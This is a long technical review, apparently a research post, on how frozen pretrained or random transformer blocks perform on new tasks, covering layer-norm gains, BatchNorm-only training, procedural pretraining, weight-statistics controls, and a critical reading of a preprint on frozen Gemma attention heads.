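GPT-2's default random weights give typical first-layer attention logits of about 0.3, and a layer-norm gain of g multiplies them by g², so a gain of 4 turns 0.3 into 4.8. In the XOR example, this raises the right pair's share of the attention from 25% to 97%.

Gains can also differ between entries. If Γ is the diagonal matrix of the 768 gains, the head uses ΓMΓ in place of M, which strengthens some directions and suppresses others. XOR involves just 40 logits, because the last five tokens see between six and ten tokens each. One layer norm has far more gains than that, so gains alone could plausibly produce the pattern even with random input and position vectors. (The trained bias β adds a score for each key that is the same for all queries, so it can draw every token's attention to the same place.)

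But attention is only part of the reason for the perfect XOR score. A gain of g also multiplies the values by g, so the attention part adds more to the residual stream. The second layer norm in each block scales the input to the feed-forward part, which responds more nonlinearly to larger inputs, and this helps with XOR.

In principle, trained position vectors could produce large attention logits without larger layer-norm gains. If a token's vector divides its length equally between the query and key directions, matching tokens have a logit of about (384 × 0.31) / 8, or 15, at a gain of 1. But the random model with trained positions and frozen layer norms scored only 59% on XOR. Either training failed to find suitable position vectors, or the frozen layers lost the result afterwards.

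### Networks with only the normalisation trained

Convolutional image networks provide more evidence that scaling and shifting random features can achieve a lot. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained only the BatchNorm gains and biases in such networks and froze all other weights, including the output layer, at random values. Like layer norm, BatchNorm has a trained gain and bias for each feature, but it normalises each feature over a batch of examples.

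A 110-layer network reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when only 8,300 of its 1.7 million weights were trained, and 93.3% when all of them were. Accuracy rose with the number of random features, from 48% with 14 layers to 82% with 866. Making the 14-layer network 32 times wider raised its accuracy to 73%.

Frankle and colleagues tested whether any trained weights would have done as well by training two randomly chosen weights per feature instead of the gain and bias. The best accuracy fell from 82% to 56%. The gains work partly by selecting features, because training brought between a quarter and a half of the gains close to zero, which switched those features off.

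On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a 200-layer network had the right class among its five best guesses 32% of the time. Training the output layer as well raised this to 57%, while training only the output layer gave 2.7%. Similarly, in the CIFAR-10 results for frozen transformers, the output layer achieves little until something adjusts the features inside the network.

These CIFAR-10 scores are higher than those of frozen GPT-2, but the networks aren't directly comparable. A convolution combines neighbouring pixels whatever its weights are, so even a random one mixes tokens in a way that suits photographs, whereas a random attention head isn't biased towards neighbours.

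Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, explain how gains can stand in for weights. Take two random matrices, A with d² rows and d columns, and B with d rows and d² columns, and put d² gains between them. Leaving aside the nonlinearity, the combined matrix has entries

(BΓA)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ Bᵢₖ γₖ Aₖⱼ

Setting this equal to a target matrix gives d² linear equations for d² gains, and Giannou and colleagues prove that these equations almost always have a solution when the matrices are random. A random network that is twice as deep and up to d times as wide can therefore reproduce any fully connected network of width d exactly. With residual connections, extra depth can replace the extra width.

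The theorem requires as many gains as the target network has weights. GPT-2 base has 18,432 gains in its 24 layer norms, about the number of entries in one 136 × 136 matrix. The theorem also covers only fully connected networks that normalise after each weight matrix, while GPT-2 has attention and normalises before. It shows that gains are more powerful than they look, but not how well a frozen transformer should do.

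Adjusting the normalisation also achieves a lot in pretrained language models. *LayerNorm (2024)* reports that training only BERT's layer norms on language tasks worked about as well as training all its biases.

### What training finds in random blocks

The derivation shows that good settings of the interface exist, but not that training will find them. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested whether training does find them, using random transformers with two layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. They trained the token embeddings, position embeddings and output layer, and froze everything in between.

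| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding the value after a marker | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Checking balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

The scores are medians over ten random starts. In the marker task, the input lists up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, and ends by repeating one of the markers. The model has to output that marker's value, which requires matching by content. In the example Zhong and Andreas plot, a first-layer head lets each value attend to its marker, and a second-layer head lets the final marker attend to the right value. Neither head's weights had been trained. When only the output layer was trained, accuracy on this task was 17.7%.

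So training can find a matching operation in random attention, even without trained layer-norm gains. Depth may explain why Lu and colleagues' random blocks failed at Bit Memory, since they used twelve layers. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of random transformer on ten-digit addition. Accuracy was 100% with two layers but 23.5% with eight and 22.9% with sixteen. They found that the vectors of different tokens become more alike as random layers accumulate, which makes the tokens harder for later layers to distinguish.

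Other recent work freezes less of the network. Dong and colleagues froze only the random query and key weights of a language model and trained the rest, and the model still retrieved 97% of values in a marker task like the one above. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (Coser, Zollo and colleagues, 2026) reports that freezing random attention raised accuracy on the greyscale CIFAR-10 task from 50.3% to 53.5%. Also freezing the feed-forward layers lowered it to 46.8%. But on Pathfinder, where the model decides whether a path connects two points in an image, freezing attention cut accuracy from 67.2% to 50%, which is chance. In *Borrowed Geometry*, random blocks also did worse than frozen Gemma blocks on copying and addition.

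### What the interface cannot do

Training the interface can't set all twelve heads in a layer independently. The heads all take the same 768 numbers per token as input, but their queries and keys together have 12 × 128 = 1,536 dimensions. By the argument above, training could freely choose the positional patterns of at most six heads, and those choices would determine the other six. Programming a head to match content uses some of the same dimensions.

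Later layers are even harder to control. All 144 heads in GPT-2 base depend on the same input matrix and position vectors, and each later layer adds only 1,536 gains and biases before its attention. Changing the position vectors to suit a head in layer 1 also changes what the heads in layer 8 receive. So the interface can strengthen or redirect what the heads do, but it can't make later heads independent of one another.

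The trained interface cannot mix information between tokens; only the frozen heads do that. Each head can pass on at most 64 numbers per token, along directions that the frozen value matrix determines.

Zhong and Andreas measured some consequences of such limits by testing how many of 262,144 arbitrary associations random transformers could memorise, each linking a pair of numbers to a third. With 128 numbers per token, the random model memorised 4.5% of them and a fully trained one 80.5%. The random model has fewer trained weights, but it also stored less in each, 0.41 bits against 2.88.

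A random transformer with 512 numbers per token was also trained to imitate the outputs of smaller random networks. It did this fairly well when the target used up to 12 numbers per token, but the error rose sharply at 16 and again at 32. Training the embeddings seems to confine the computation to a few directions in which the random weights happen to do something useful. That is enough for adding numbers or finding a marker, but not for a task that needs many operations at once. When modelling simple children's stories, a random transformer with 512 numbers per token and about 10 million trained weights only matched a fully trained one with 32 numbers per token and 0.7 million weights.

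## Does it matter what the blocks were pretrained on?

Lu and colleagues repeated their experiment, replacing the GPT-2 blocks with two sets that had never processed text. One set came from a vision transformer (ViT), which processes images as sequences of patches and had been trained to classify the labelled images of ImageNet-21k. They trained the other set themselves on Bit Memory, then froze it for all the tasks.

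### Blocks from text, bits and photographs

The table gives accuracy in percent. All blocks are frozen, and the interface is trained as before.

| Blocks pretrained on | Bit Memory | Bit XOR | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 LRA | Homology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (GPT-2) | 100 | 100 | 38.4 | 98.0 | 68.2 | 38.6 | 12.7 |
| Photographs (ViT) | 100 | 100 | 37.4 | 97.8 | 72.5 | 43.0 | 7.5 |
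| Bit Memory | 100 | 100 | 35.4 | 97.8 | 62.6 | 36.7 | 7.8 |
| Nothing (random) | 75.8 | 100 | 34.3 | 91.7 | 61.7 | 36.1 | 9.3 |

The ViT beats GPT-2 by more than four points on both CIFAR-10 tasks. Its lead on the first is unsurprising, because blocks trained on photographs are being reused on photographs. Its lead on the second is more surprising, because the ViT had learned from patches and now received one grey pixel at a time. The ViT also has no causal mask, but that probably explains little of its lead on CIFAR-10, since BERT has none either and scored only 68.8%.

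GPT-2 clearly wins only on homology. Lu and colleagues suggest that proteins resemble language because both consist of discrete units with a kind of grammar. GPT-2 leads the ViT by about 37 of the 718 test proteins, which is more than sampling error would usually produce, though each score comes from a single training run. The ViT and the bit-trained blocks both score below random blocks on this task, and below the 9% that a classifier can reach without using the order of the amino acids.

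The bit-trained blocks are the study's closest test of a single operation, because Bit Memory teaches retrieval by similarity and very little else. Pretraining on it closes 97% of the gap between random blocks and GPT-2 on MNIST, but MNIST is a poor test because random blocks reach 98.0% accuracy once the learning rate is tuned. It closes about a quarter of the gap on ListOps and CIFAR-10 LRA, and only 14% on CIFAR-10. If GPT-2's blocks help on photographs because of something they learned, that is mostly something other than retrieval. The bit-trained blocks also needed about six times as many steps as GPT-2 on Bit XOR, though still far fewer than random blocks.

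These results are evidence against translation into language as a general explanation, because the bit-trained blocks match GPT-2 on both bit tasks and on MNIST without having learned any words. GPT-2 might still solve those tasks by some sort of translation, but the tasks don't require it.

### Copying the mean and spread of GPT-2's weights

To control for scale, Lu and colleagues matched the mean and standard deviation of random weights to GPT-2's in each layer. They did the same for the biases, layer norms and position embeddings.

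| Initial weights | Bit Memory | Bit XOR | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 LRA | Homology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 | 100 | 38.4 | 98.0 | 68.2 | 38.6 | 12.7 |
| Random, GPT-2's statistics | 100 | 100 | 37.4 | 97.2 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 11.0 |
| Random, default statistics | 75.8 | 100 | 34.3 | 91.7 | 61.7 | 36.1 | 9.3 |
| Share of GPT-2's lead recovered | 100% | – | 76% | 87% | none | none | 50% |

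On photographs, the data support Lu and colleagues' view that better initial statistics don't explain the benefit of pretraining. Random weights with statistics copied from the pretrained model did 5.2 points worse than default random weights on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 points worse on CIFAR-10 LRA. But on Bit Memory, ListOps and MNIST, the same table suggests that most of what looked like the effect of learned computation came from the scale of the initial weights.

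The split between tasks might come from how sharply the random heads attend. Larger weights concentrate attention on fewer tokens, which could help when a token must attend to one particular other token, as in Bit Memory, and hurt when averaging over much of an image works better. The learning rate may also be responsible, because all three models used the same one and weights of different sizes may need different rates. Changing the weight statistics can partly substitute for tuning the rate. On MNIST, copying GPT-2's statistics helped random blocks nearly as much as tuning the rate did in the retest by Rothermel and colleagues.

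This control tests the scale of the weights, which is only part of the conditioning view. The usual measure of conditioning is the condition number of a matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value:

κ(W) = σ_max / σ_min

κ measures how much more the matrix stretches one direction than another, and it equals 1 when the matrix stretches all directions equally. Multiplying the matrix by a constant scales both singular values by the same factor, so κ does not change.

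A rough calculation shows that the control changed the conditioning very little. The singular values of a 768 × 64 matrix of independent random numbers with mean zero lie between about (√768 − √64) and (√768 + √64) times the standard deviation. The condition number of one head's query matrix, which is the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest, is therefore close to 35.7 / 19.7, or 1.8, whatever the standard deviation. Unless the means in GPT-2's layers are far from zero, both kinds of random weights in the table have nearly the same condition number.

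### Better starting weights without any data

Other researchers have studied how much designing the initial weights helps. They train all the weights afterwards, so their experiments test whether a block is a good starting point for training rather than whether it works frozen. In 2022, Wu, Li and Liang reported that random initial weights kept part of the advantage of pretraining on simple synthetic sequences when they matched only the statistics of the pretrained weights.

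Saratchandran and Lucey (2026), in *Conditioned Initialization for Attention*, work on the condition number directly. They consider the Jacobian J of an attention head, the table of derivatives of its output with respect to its weights, and prove that

κ(J) ≤ κ(X)³ · κ(Λ) · κ(W_V) · (κ(W_Q) + κ(W_K)) + κ(X) · κ(S)

where X holds the incoming token vectors, S the attention weights and Λ the derivative of the softmax. A designer controls only the three weight matrices. Saratchandran and Lucey start each value matrix as an identity matrix cut to size, and each query and key matrix as a random matrix whose columns have length one and stand at right angles. All three then have a condition number of 1. For heads of the size above, this reduces the part of the bound that depends on the weights from about 6.6 to 2.

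The bound is loose, and Saratchandran and Lucey acknowledge that lowering it doesn't guarantee a better-conditioned Jacobian. But they measured lower condition numbers throughout training, and the models improved. On ImageNet, a standard ViT's accuracy rose from 80.3% to 81.5%, and four other vision transformers gained at least 0.9 points and at most 1.1 or 1.2. Four of the five models reached the default initialization's accuracy 20 to 30% sooner. On ListOps, a transformer with a form of attention that needs less computation went from 37.1% to 37.9%.

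The gain was much larger on a small collection of pet photographs, where accuracy rose from 26.7% to 47.7%. An older method called mimetic initialization also reached 47.7%. It imitates a pattern found in trained transformers, in which the product of a head's query and key matrices is close to diagonal. Such a head scores tokens by their similarity from the start, so mimetic initialization arguably installs a ready-made matching operation. Saratchandran and Lucey's query and key matrices are independent of each other, so their product has no such pattern. The tie between the two methods suggests that the matching operation isn't what helps on pet photographs.

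So a network can gain a lot from initial weights that were not learned from data. This makes the conditioning view more credible than the control with copied statistics did, but only for networks that then train their attention weights, because J contains derivatives with respect to the weights that a frozen model never changes.

### Text as a starting point for distant data

The same question about pretraining data arises when a language model is trained further on something quite different. In 2021, Kao and Lee fine-tuned BERT to classify DNA, proteins and music. It learned faster and scored higher than the same network started from random weights. A comparison with random weights alone can't show whether pretraining on language mattered or whether pretraining on other data would have worked as well.

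Researchers did run that comparison in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try anything out. The Decision Transformer treats this as sequence prediction. It reads a history of states, actions and returns-to-go, where the return-to-go is the sum of all rewards from that point to the end:

R̂ₙ = rₙ + rₙ₊₁ + … + r_N

A Decision Transformer learns to predict the next action from records of past states, actions and returns. To use it, one specifies a high return and carries out the actions it predicts. Reid and colleagues found in 2022 that pretraining this model on Wikipedia made it better at controlling simulated robots, while pretraining it on sequences of pixels made it worse. Takagi studied the reasons that same year, and both he and Reid's group suspected that features of language, such as its rich long-range context,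 were responsible.

*Pre-Training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced Wikipedia with pretraining data from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chain had 100 states and random transition probabilities unrelated to robots. The paper tested each model on 12 datasets with 20 random seeds, using a score where 100 is roughly expert performance.

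| Pretraining | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Markov chain, next state depends on the last one | 73.6 |
| Markov chain, on the last two | 73.0 |
| Markov chain, on the last five | 71.8 |

Pretraining on the chain worked better than pretraining on Wikipedia, with a quarter as many updates. Adding longer dependencies didn't help. Wang and colleagues also tried states drawn independently at random, where there is nothing to predict, and these beat Wikipedia too.

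Operations learned in attention don't easily explain these results. In a one-step chain, the current token contains all the available information about the next, so a model can predict optimally without moving information between tokens. When states are independent, looking at other tokens doesn't help. Wang and colleagues also found that synthetic pretraining improved a standard algorithm whose network has no attention. Some general improvement in the weights, of the kind the conditioning view describes, fits these results much better.

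Wikipedia may help in a different way, since two kinds of pretraining can produce similar gains for different reasons. The gain from Wikipedia is also small and uneven. Half of it comes from one dataset, in which a one-legged robot hops, and on four of the twelve datasets the pretrained model scored lower than the model without pretraining.

### Pretraining on procedural data

A Markov chain contains almost no structure to learn. Since 2025, a group of researchers in Australia, Switzerland and Britain has pretrained transformers on procedural data that do require particular operations, such as copying a sequence or closing brackets in the right order. All of these studies train every weight after the transfer, so they test whether the pretrained weights are a good starting point. They can't show that the same blocks would work frozen, because later training can repair or overwrite whatever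 doesn't fit the new task.

*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) pretrains very small transformers, with two layers and 16 numbers per token, and then trains them on other tasks. One is haystack search, a task from Zhong and Andreas in which the model must find an earlier marker and output the value next to it. The paper compares transferring the whole model with keeping only the attention weights or only the feed-forward weights and resetting the rest to random values. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to more kinds of data. The table gives accuracy on haystack search, averaged over ten seeds. A model trained from random weights reaches 11.3%.

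| Pretraining data | Example | Whole model | Attention only | Feed-forward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1 2 3 → 1 2 3 | 18.8% | 99.0% | 7.0% |
| Stack memory (P removes the newest item) | 1 2 3 P → 2 1 | 55.2% | 98.9% | 7.1% |
| Reversal | 1 2 3 → 3 2 1 | 33.3% | 98.6% | 7.3% |
| Deleting a given item | 1 2 3, 2 → 1 3 | 52.6% | 91.8% | 8.4% |
| Removing duplicates | 1 2 2 → 1 2 | 18.9% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
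| Merging two lists | 1 2, 2 3 → 1 2 3 | 9.8% | 11.7% | 8.2% |
| Nested brackets, four kinds | ( [ { } ] ) | 98.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| Cellular automaton | rows of bits changing by a fixed rule | 10.5% | 11.6% | 8.7% |

With copying, discarding everything except the attention weights raises accuracy from 18.8% to 99.0%. In both tasks, a model can find the earlier occurrence of the current token and output what came after it. The attention weights carried this operation over to the new task even though the embeddings and feed-forward layers were random. This is some of the clearest evidence that what attention learns on one kind of sequence can be reused on another.

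Part of the jump over whole-model transfer may come from the embeddings rather than from removing the old feed-forward weights. When the symbols of the two tasks don't correspond, whole-model transfer gives every token the same initial embedding, the average of the pretrained ones. Attention-only transfer gives them different random embeddings, which is better for a task that requires telling markers apart. Identical embeddings don't make the task impossible, though, since the model pretrained on brackets started with them and reached 98.3%.

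The bracket result is the reverse of the others, since transferring the whole model works and transferring only the attention layers fails. What the model learned from brackets therefore depends on several parts of the network working together. Pretraining on merging two lists transfers nothing, even though that task also involves removing duplicates. Shinnick and colleagues say they have no basic explanation for why one kind of data helps and another doesn't.

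The wrong pretraining can also greatly reduce accuracy. On sorting, a model pretrained on copying reached 19.9% when all its weights were transferred, compared with 82.7% from random weights. Transferring only its attention weights gave 91.3%. When adding numbers written with the last digit first, pretraining on copying lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 42.7%, and transferring only the attention weights didn't fix this. Some of these results varied widely between seeds. The standard deviation for removing duplicates with only the attention weights transferred is 27 points, so at least some of the ten runs must have failed.

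### Is the gain from procedural data just a matter of scale?

Shinnick and colleagues tested this with a stricter version of the control used on GPT-2. They shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer, which keeps every value but destroys their arrangement, and then trained the model as usual.

| Task | Pretrained | Pretrained, then shuffled | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haystack search | 98.9% | 17.2% | 11.3% |
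| Addition | 87.8% | 61.0% | 59.1% |
| Sorting | 98.7% | 94.2% | 82.7% |
| Predicting a word in simple stories | 41.6% | 41.1% | 40.2% |

Nearly all of the benefit depends on the arrangement of the weights for haystack search and addition, but shuffled weights keep about two thirds of it or more for sorting and word prediction. The results with GPT-2's statistics also varied by task. There, random weights of the right scale were enough for retrieval on Bit Memory with twelve frozen layers, while retrieval here needed structured weights. The models here are far narrower, and a random head has much less room to match tokens in 16 dimensions than in 768.

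Jiang and colleagues also asked whether pretraining simply makes attention sharper. They measured the sharpness of a head by its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the attention given to token i. A head that divides its attention equally among n tokens has an entropy of log n. After pretraining on stack memory and training on haystack search, five of the eight heads had an entropy near 0.8, equivalent to attending to about two tokens, and the other three were near 3.0, or about twenty tokens. Transferring just the three sharpest heads preserved the whole benefit. But when they forced three heads of an ordinary model to be equally sharp, it did much worse. It matters which tokens a head picks out, and sharpness alone doesn't supply that.

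As a further control, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols within each procedural sequence, so the model saw the same symbols in no meaningful order. The benefit disappeared on haystack search, where accuracy fell to 10.3%. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, independent random states were enough to produce a benefit.

### Language and code

In larger models, attention isn't always the part worth keeping. Jiang and colleagues gave models the size of GPT-2 base a short phase of procedural data and then trained them on text, program code or mathematics problems. The best choice of weights to carry over differed between domains:

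| Later training data | Best transfer |
|---|---|
| Java code without documentation | attention only |
| Wikipedia and general web text | feed-forward only |
| Code with documentation | whole model |
| Mathematics problems in words | whole model |

Procedural pretraining gives moderate gains. After training on 2.1 million procedural tokens, a model needed 55% of the usual web text to reach the same loss, or 42% when only the feed-forward weights were kept. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, procedural pretraining lowered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, from 28.8 to 27.3 on web text and from 3.45 to 3.36 on code.

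The result for natural language fits poorly with the view that general computation happens in attention. Many researchers think that feed-forward layers store a language model's facts. Procedural data contain no facts, so it is unclear what these layers learn from them that helps with English. The result fits the broader claim that abstract sequences can prepare a whole transformer for real data, but the frozen GPT-2 experiments were about token mixing.

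Shinnick and colleagues found that a model learned to multiply five-digit numbers better after pretraining on well-chosen procedural data than after pretraining on web text. Text is therefore not the best pretraining data for every symbolic task, even though it contains a much greater variety of patterns.

### Molecules

Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, moved on to chemistry, using a transformer that reads molecules written as strings of letters and brackets. During procedural pretraining they kept the token embeddings fixed at random values and trained the blocks, the reverse of the frozen GPT-2 design. This ensures that anything useful the model learns at this stage is learned by the blocks.

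They then pretrained the model on 250,000 molecules and trained it to predict how readily a compound dissolves in fat. Training it to reverse sequences first, before the molecules, reduced the error by 4.8%. A publicly released version of the model, pretrained on about 100 million molecules, had an error 5.35% lower than their baseline. On a dataset of only 642 molecules, four of the five procedural tasks made the result worse, but the released model also did worse than the baseline, so the dataset may be too small to show whether the tasks help.

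Similarity between the pretraining data and the molecular data didn't predict success. Nested brackets look much like the notation for branches in a molecule, and one task used the chemical notation itself, but pretraining on reversal worked better than either. To find which weights carried the benefit, Friedemann and colleagues left out the pretraining on molecules. For reversal and two kinds of bracket sequence, carrying over only the attention weights worked at least as well as carrying over all the blocks, while carrying over only the feed-forward weights lost most of the benefit. For a task about shortest paths, both sets of weights were needed.

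Too much procedural training made later results worse. With 128 kinds of nested brackets, 500 steps lowered the later error by 7.7% relative to random weights, but 24,000 steps raised it by 13.3%. The benefit usually peaked before the model had fully solved the procedural task. Keeping only the attention weights slowed the decline, which suggests that the feed-forward layers specialise more. Text may avoid this problem because no model predicts it perfectly, but the study didn't include text. Each procedural model comes from a single pretraining run, with three seeds for most of the later training.

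### Images

The evidence that the benefit comes from attention is weakest for images. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used 1% of the training budget to train a ViT on nested brackets before training it on images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.5% to 79.2%, and the model could match an ordinary ViT with 28% fewer images. Mimetic initialization, which requires no training, reached 78.7%.

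On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they tested which weights mattered by shuffling some of them after the bracket phase.

| Weights after the bracket phase | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 71.98% | 100% |
| Feed-forward weights shuffled | 70.71% | 63% |
| Attention weights shuffled | 70.57% | 59% |
| All weights shuffled | 69.51% | 29% |
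| Random from the start | 68.52% | – |

Attention and feed-forward layers contribute about equally to the gain here. More than a quarter of the gain remains when all the weights are shuffled, although Shinnick and colleagues describe it as almost entirely lost. The remaining part must come from the size of the weights. Most of the gain comes from late in the network, since the last four of the twelve layers alone reached 71.66% accuracy. Pretraining on copied strings, which had greatly helped haystack search, lowered accuracy on photographs to 66.44%.

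In a later study, *Procedural Core*, Shinnick, Internò and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on brackets, whose ten middle layers shared the same weights, and copied the result to fill a ViT about 85 times as large. This raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.6% to 79.8%. Much of the gain remained after they shuffled the query and key weights, while shuffling the value and output weights caused the largest drop. So the useful part of the bracket training lay mostly in what the attention heads pass on, rather than in the kind of rule for choosing tokens that retrieval and copying require.

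Shinnick and colleagues trace much of the effect to a known fault in vision transformers: they tend to develop a few tokens with very large vectors, often in uninformative parts of a picture. In the ordinary model, these tokens received up to 50.4% of the attention in a layer. Starting from the bracket-trained weights reduced this to 17.7%, and the model became better at tasks that depend on local detail, such as outlining objects. With a more heavily optimised training recipe, the advantage in ImageNet classification disappeared, but some of the gains in outlining and locating objects remained.

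## What frozen attention heads do with new data

Comparing kinds of pretraining data shows which blocks help on a new task, but not what their attention heads do. Lu and colleagues' attention maps for the first layer of frozen GPT-2 give some idea, but only the maps for the two bit tasks are easy to read.

### Attention maps on the bit tasks

In the Bit XOR attention map, each output token attends to the two bits it has to combine. This is poor evidence that GPT-2 learned this operation from text, because trained position vectors can give even a random head the same pattern, and random blocks also show it. The pattern is weaker in random blocks, with more attention on the tokens in between, but the small scale of default random weights could explain that.

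The Bit Memory attention map is better evidence. Any of the five stored strings can be the right one, so a fixed preference for certain positions couldn't produce the pattern, and the layer must be comparing contents. It is less clear whether the layer learned to do this from text. Blocks with default random weights fail at this task, but random blocks with GPT-2's weight statistics solve it, so the GPT-2 map should be compared with theirs. If their heads also pick out the matching string, the GPT-2 map isn't evidence that the layer learned to compare contents from text.

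Heads can learn to match tokens even when their query and key weights never change. Dong and colleagues found induction heads in their language model with frozen random query and key weights. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. In another version, where attention didn't depend on the input, accuracy on their marker task was 11% instead of 97%. Matching therefore needs attention that depends on the input, but it doesn't need query and key weights trained on text.

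The heads may still do something useful on the other five tasks, even though their attention shows no readable pattern there. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences of nested brackets. The obvious method is to attend to the last bracket still open, but models with at least 97% accuracy typically showed no such pattern. Wen and colleagues also proved that the second layer can spread its attention evenly over all tokens and still support perfect predictions.

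An attention map shows which tokens a head attends to, but not what information it passes on. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured both in four vision-language models that had to find the right picture among several. They ranked heads by how reliably each head attended to that picture, and then by how well a small trained network could identify the picture from its output. Only 35 to 47 heads were in the top 100 of both rankings. Switching off these heads did the most consistent damage, while switching off heads in only one top 100 often did little more damage than switching off random heads.

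### Two measurements of the same heads

Head ablation tests whether the model's answers depend on a head, which an attention map does not show. But setting a head's output to zero also changes the input to every later layer, so later heads may start attending to different tokens. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes an alternative, which is to run the intact model first, record all its attention weights, and reuse them while the head is off. The paper reports similar results from both methods.

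Ablating heads on the new task alone can't show reuse, since some heads will matter in any network. Showing reuse also requires knowing what the same heads do with text. *Borrowed Geometry*, a May 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Abay Bektursun, attempts to measure both.

Bektursun froze layers 24 to 29 of Gemma 4 31B, which have 32 attention heads each (192 in total), and trained a linear encoder and decoder around them. A fixed step after the encoder rescales each of the 5,376 entries of a token's vector to match Gemma's statistics on English prose, so new data enter the frozen layers at roughly the scale of text. Some versions also have an external memory and about 6.1 million trained weights, but a version with three frozen layers and 113,000 trained weights did almost as well on copying and recall.

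The preprint says Gemma was pretrained only on text, which is wrong. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says the pretraining data include images, and the company's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, lists both text and images as inputs for this version. Robot states and vectors of bits were probably still new to the blocks, but we can't attribute everything the heads do to pretraining on text.

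To measure copying in English, Bektursun ran 95 sentences through the model and scored how strongly each head attends to tokens that match the current word. Of the 192 heads, 38 scored at least 1.5 times the average. The second measurement uses four tasks with bit strings: copying a string, recalling the item that goes with a cue, adding two binary numbers, and predicting the next row of Rule 90, a cellular automaton in which each new bit is the exclusive-or of its two neighbours. After training the interface on a task, Bektursun zeroed one head at a time and measured how much the share of wrong bits rose. Guessing gives a share of 0.5.

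The table lists every head that was among the two most damaging on some task. L26.28 means head 28 in layer 26.

| Head | Rank for copying in English, of 192 | Score relative to average | Rise in error when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L26.28 | 4 | 3.7 | copying 0.221 |
| L27.28 | 19 | 2.6 | copying 0.244, addition 0.215 |
| L27.3 | 29 | 1.7 | Rule 90 0.221, addition 0.172 |
| L27.2 | 31 | 1.7 | recall 0.097 |
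| L28.2 | 114 | – | Rule 90 0.122 |

Bektursun names the first four as heads that work similarly on text and bits. Four heads drawn at random would all be among the 38 highest scorers with probability 0.0013. Allowing for a choice between three attention scores and three cutoffs raises the probability to 0.013.

Both figures exclude L28.2, the one miss. Including it makes four hits out of five and gives 0.006, which Bektursun also reports. If the same correction raised that figure tenfold too, it would be about 0.06, which most researchers would not call significant.

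The pattern is also hard to see beyond the heads whose removal does the most damage. Across the four tasks, removing a head raised the error by more than 0.05 in 141 cases, and Bektursun classes 24 of these (17%) as copying heads. Copying heads make up 20% of the slice, so on this count they are no more common among the heads that matter than in the slice as a whole. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Bektursun assigns each case to its dominant function and some copying heads may be counted under another one.

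The English score also measures only attention. Bektursun did not remove the heads while Gemma processed text, so we don't know whether they matter for copying words. Park and colleagues' results suggest that many heads that attend to the right place pass on little useful information.

### Random and fully trained controls on the bit tasks

As a random control, Bektursun built a frozen six-layer transformer of the same width, with GPT-2's initialization. The table compares its error on sequences of length 30 with the errors of frozen Gemma and a small transformer of 6.4 million weights trained from scratch.

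| Task | Frozen Gemma | Frozen random, two seeds | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.181 | 0.283, 0.308 | 0.068 |
| Recall | 0.051 | – | 0.432 |
| Rule 90 | 0.252 | 0.474, 0.493 | 0.164 |
| Addition | 0.209 | 0.380, 0.379 | – |
| Nested brackets | 0.027 | – | 0.0011 |

Gemma's blocks clearly beat the random ones. This control avoids one problem with earlier controls, because random query and key weights of this scale produce attention logits of around 2 at this width, compared with 0.3 in GPT-2 base. But Bektursun doesn't train the layer norms inside the blocks, and in Lu and colleagues' experiments, random blocks depended on training them far more than pretrained blocks did. Both models also use a single untuned learning rate. The preprint cites Rothermel and colleagues' 2021 critique of untuned learning rates but credits it to "Naik and Gupta".

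Frozen Gemma is much better at recall than the trained transformer, which learned the task for sequences of length 4 but stayed at chance from length 8. This looks like a training failure, because another result in the preprint shows that a small transformer can do the task. Bektursun trained a four-layer model with 5.3 million weights, which had an error of 0.408 after normal training and 0.051 when it was first trained to imitate frozen Gemma's internal states (in one run). Pretrained blocks may therefore help mainly by supplying a solution that ordinary training has trouble finding.

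On Rule 90, frozen Gemma is almost perfect at length 20, the longest in training, with an error of 0.0001 against 0.022 for the trained transformer. At length 30, the trained transformer has the lower error. It also does better at copying, the task closest to the heads' supposed function.

### The robot experiment

The main cross-modal result comes from another offline reinforcement learning task, in which a simulated robot arm has to move two cubes. Bektursun placed a single frozen Gemma layer inside the learning system. With pretrained weights from layer 26, the system succeeded in 60.2% of attempts, averaged over three seeds, compared with 0.9% when the same layer had random weights. A published method that trains all its own weights reaches 74%.

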